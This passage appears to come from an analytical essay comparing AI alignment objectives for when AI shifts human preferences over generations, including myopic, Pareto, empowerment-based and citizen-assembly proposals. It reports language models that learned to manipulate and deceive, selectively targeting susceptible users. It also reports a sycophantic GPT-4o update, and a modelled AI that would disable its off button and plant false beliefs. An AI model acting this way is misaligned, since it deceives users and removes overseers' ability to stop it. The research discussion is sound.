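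Developers already train chatbots in a way that resembles this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers after reading them, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. An answer can win the comparison by flattering the reader, sounding confident or leaving out an awkward fact. The resemblance depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, people judge the answer after its last step, but if the whole answer is one step, the training is closer to the myopic objective.

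### Trying to leave people's preferences alone

Under the natural shifts objective, the AI judges each step by the preferences people would have had by then without it. It therefore allows for people growing up and changing their minds. Across generations, it would judge the heirs' society by the ratings of heirs raised under human direction, who will never exist if the handover goes ahead. Bykvist objects to theories of this kind because they judge an outcome by preferences that nobody in it has. The objective also doesn't remove the influence incentive. Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone, so the best policy under this objective is still to make him a poet.

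The constrained objective does rule out influence, because the AI may use only policies that leave the course of people's preferences unchanged. In most of the paper's examples, the best remaining policy is to do nothing. An AI tutor that made a pupil curious about history would break the rule.

A myopic system optimizes only the reward at the current step, so it has no incentive to change people for a later reward. It would not try to convert Bob to conspiracy theories, but if he already believed them, it would keep showing them to him. But some influence brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces trust later, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A short horizon would not prevent gradual disempowerment either. Handing one more office over to AI might improve services every year, and a myopic system would not count the effect on what the next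 generation wants.

Some systems also optimise over a longer period than their designers realise. Suppose a video site predicts how long a visitor will stay after each possible recommendation, always shows the video with the highest prediction, and retrains on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, the site will end up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

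### One chosen self, or a veto for every self

Under the privileged objective, designers choose a single frame of mind and judge everything by it. They might choose what people would want if those people knew more, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. This works well if the designers choose well, but the model includes no method for choosing, and the founders and heirs would choose differently. Serving the chosen preferences can also move people away from them, as it did with Derek.

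Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability), does not require anyone to choose between past, present and future preferences. A policy passes only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every frame of mind they could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other policy could improve on in one frame of mind without being rated lower in another. Their example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would rank the two careers differently after becoming a cook than after becoming a teacher, but would think staying stuck was worst in both cases, so the AI may encourage either career. The rule extends Pettigrew's idea that a nudge is acceptable if people approve of it both before and after.

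When preferences conflict as sharply as Bob's, the AI's only option is to do nothing. Doing nothing always passes the test, and *Constructive Alignment* objects that in practice it would often be the only advice. Handing power to AI systems would fail the test because the founders would veto it. But if AI systems already run society and "doing nothing" means leaving them in place, returning power to people would also fail, because the heirs would veto that.

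### What is "doing nothing" once AI runs society?

Three of the eight objectives, and the definition of influence, depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing. That baseline is hard to settle even for social media, where researchers have compared recommendation systems with chronological feeds, random posts, other recommendation systems and no platform.

Deciding what "doing nothing" means is harder still for a society that has depended on AI for generations. If it means switching the systems off, the water supply and hospitals might fail. Almost any policy would then be better than doing nothing, so ParetoUD would rule out very little. If doing nothing means letting the present systems carry on, the influence they already have counts as natural. The founders would prefer a comparison with a history in which people had stayed in charge, but after several generations nobody could say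 what people in that history would want.

Carroll and colleagues reply that designers should be especially cautious about influence where the comparison is hard to define. This advice is good before a handover but less useful to the heirs, whose only way to be cautious may be to keep the systems they have.

### Do trained systems learn to influence people?

The examples with Bob, Diana and Derek are small and invented. They prove that each objective can go wrong, but not that real systems will discover these policies.

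In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their co-authors trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, which would make the problem easy to miss in a test.

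Evidence also comes from real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered people excessively. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened a signal that kept flattery in check. The user ratings of Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that the same pressure to please exists in other AI systems.

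These cases concern approval of single answers or short conversations. They show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not that a system would learn to change a basic want over years to make it easier to satisfy. The incentive to do so grows with the horizon, by Theorem 1, and no experiment has lasted nearly as long as the heirs' case would require.

### Standards for a role

Carroll also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) with Tan Zhi-Xuan, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. They argue that preferences are the wrong target. In their view, an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role, such as tutor or assistant, and that are negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role.

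This avoids weighing Bob's two frames of mind against each other. We expect a civil servant not to campaign for her own department, even if voters would later be glad she had. A similar standard could forbid AI administrators from making people fonder of AI administration, and breaking it would still be wrong if the heirs ended up content.

But heirs cannot take part in negotiations held before they are born, and they may want to rewrite the standards later. If people raised by AI tutors decide that a good tutor teaches children to trust AI, the new standard will have everyone's agreement. The founders would need a reason for the old standard to still bind them, and "we agreed on it first" gives priority to earlier preferences, just as the initial objective does.

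### Limits on how far preferences may move

*Constructive Alignment* starts from a similar model but separates beliefs from preferences. The AI pursues its best estimate of people's well-being, which includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, so the proposal goes beyond the preference view. It does so within five limits:

- People's short-term wants and long-term values must not conflict too much.
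- At the end, people must endorse how things went.
- Their preferences must stay close to what they would have been under some baseline.
- The AI must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences.
- The less certain the AI is about what people want, the more it must keep their options open.

Contented heirs easily meet the conditions on inner conflict and endorsement. They feel no inner conflict, and the paper's test of endorsement uses people's final preferences, so it has the same weakness as the final objective. The rule about factual errors would stop AI-run schools from teaching that human governments had always failed, but not from making politics seem dull.

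The limit on influence is more promising for the founders. It caps the gap between people's preferences and the baseline at each step, and also the sum of these gaps over time. The paper describes the cap at each step as a limit on speed, but the formula limits the size of the gap, however slowly it grows. If heirs rate AI direction at 8 when they would otherwise have rated it 3, the gap is 5 points, and a cap of 1 point would forbid it even if the change were gradual.

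The cap on the sum is very strict over long periods. A lasting gap of 1 point would use up a total allowance of 20 in 20 steps, even if people were glad of the change. Designers might reset the baseline each generation to avoid this, but preferences could then move by 1 point each time, going from 3 to 8 in five generations. The paper leaves the choice of baseline open. It suggests minimal intervention for some purposes and a human tutor for education, and notes that a baseline of no intervention works badly where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

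### Preserving power instead of satisfying wants

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead proposes rewarding an AI system for people's power to reach a wide range of goals they might have. The system needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, but it doesn't try to find out which goals they actually have.

They measure a person's power as

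I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is her chance of reaching goal *g*, reduced for delay, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it at 2. Ignoring delay, someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of eight goals she chooses then has 3 bits of power. If she had only an even chance of reaching each, she would have 1 bit.

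The formula for combining different people's power gives the most weight to those who have the least. If four people each start with a choice between two goals, then at one setting of the formula, no gain to three of them could make up for taking away the fourth person's choice.

This removes the reward for making people easier to please. An AI system that brought the heirs to stop caring about elections would earn no reward for their indifference, and it would lose some if they could no longer bring elections back. The objective therefore protects an option that nobody wants, as Raz's standard of adequate options does. A strict preference theorist will ask why that option is worth protecting.

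Heitzig and Potham's proposal may not protect self-government very strongly, because it counts every goal equally. A person who can be sure of reaching any of 1,000 goals has 9.966 bits of power, and losing one goal reduces that to 9.964. If losing self-government opened up two new goals, her power would rise. The strength of the protection depends heavily on how finely the designers divide up the goals, since "people govern themselves" could be one goal or hundreds, one for each way of doing it. People can also achieve self-government only together, while the main formula measures what each person can achieve given how others are likely to act. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure the power of groups instead.

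Heitzig and Potham also work out how such a system would behave in simple situations. It would ask people to confirm orders they might have given by mistake, and it would usually let them pause it. But in most cases it would disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would end its help for good. Founders who want a way out may care most about that button, so they would find this alarming. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. These predictions come from small models, and the paper does not test them on a trained system.

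### Setting the rules before wants shift

Sahoo argues that people may not object to a cultural change that also alters how they judge it, so the rules have to be set before the change happens. Sahoo proposes permanent citizen assemblies, with members chosen by lot and guaranteed places for minority cultures. Before companies could release a new kind of AI system that affects culture, such as AI companions, an assembly would decide what role it may play, and regulators would have to follow that decision.

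The first assemblies would consist of founders, who could ban AI tutors from promoting AI government before any child had been taught by one. No one would have to calculate how much preferences had changed. The guaranteed places might also give a self-governing minority a voice long after most people had lost interest in self-government.

But the assemblies would meet again every eighteen months, and their later members would be people AI had helped to raise. Sahoo accepts that a community might legitimately choose more AI in its culture, and says the framework must respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it. The proposal therefore starts close to the initial objective and gradually becomes more like the real-time one.

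The measurements meant to warn the assemblies could drift as well. One of them divides the variety of AI-made culture by the variety of human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1. If AI-made culture has a variety of 2 and human-made culture has a variety of 4, the score is 0.5. If the variety of human-made culture then fell to 2, the score would rise to 1, although there was less variety than before. Sahoo sees the problem and would have the assemblies reset the standard, but by then their members might have grown up with the narrower culture and think it normal.
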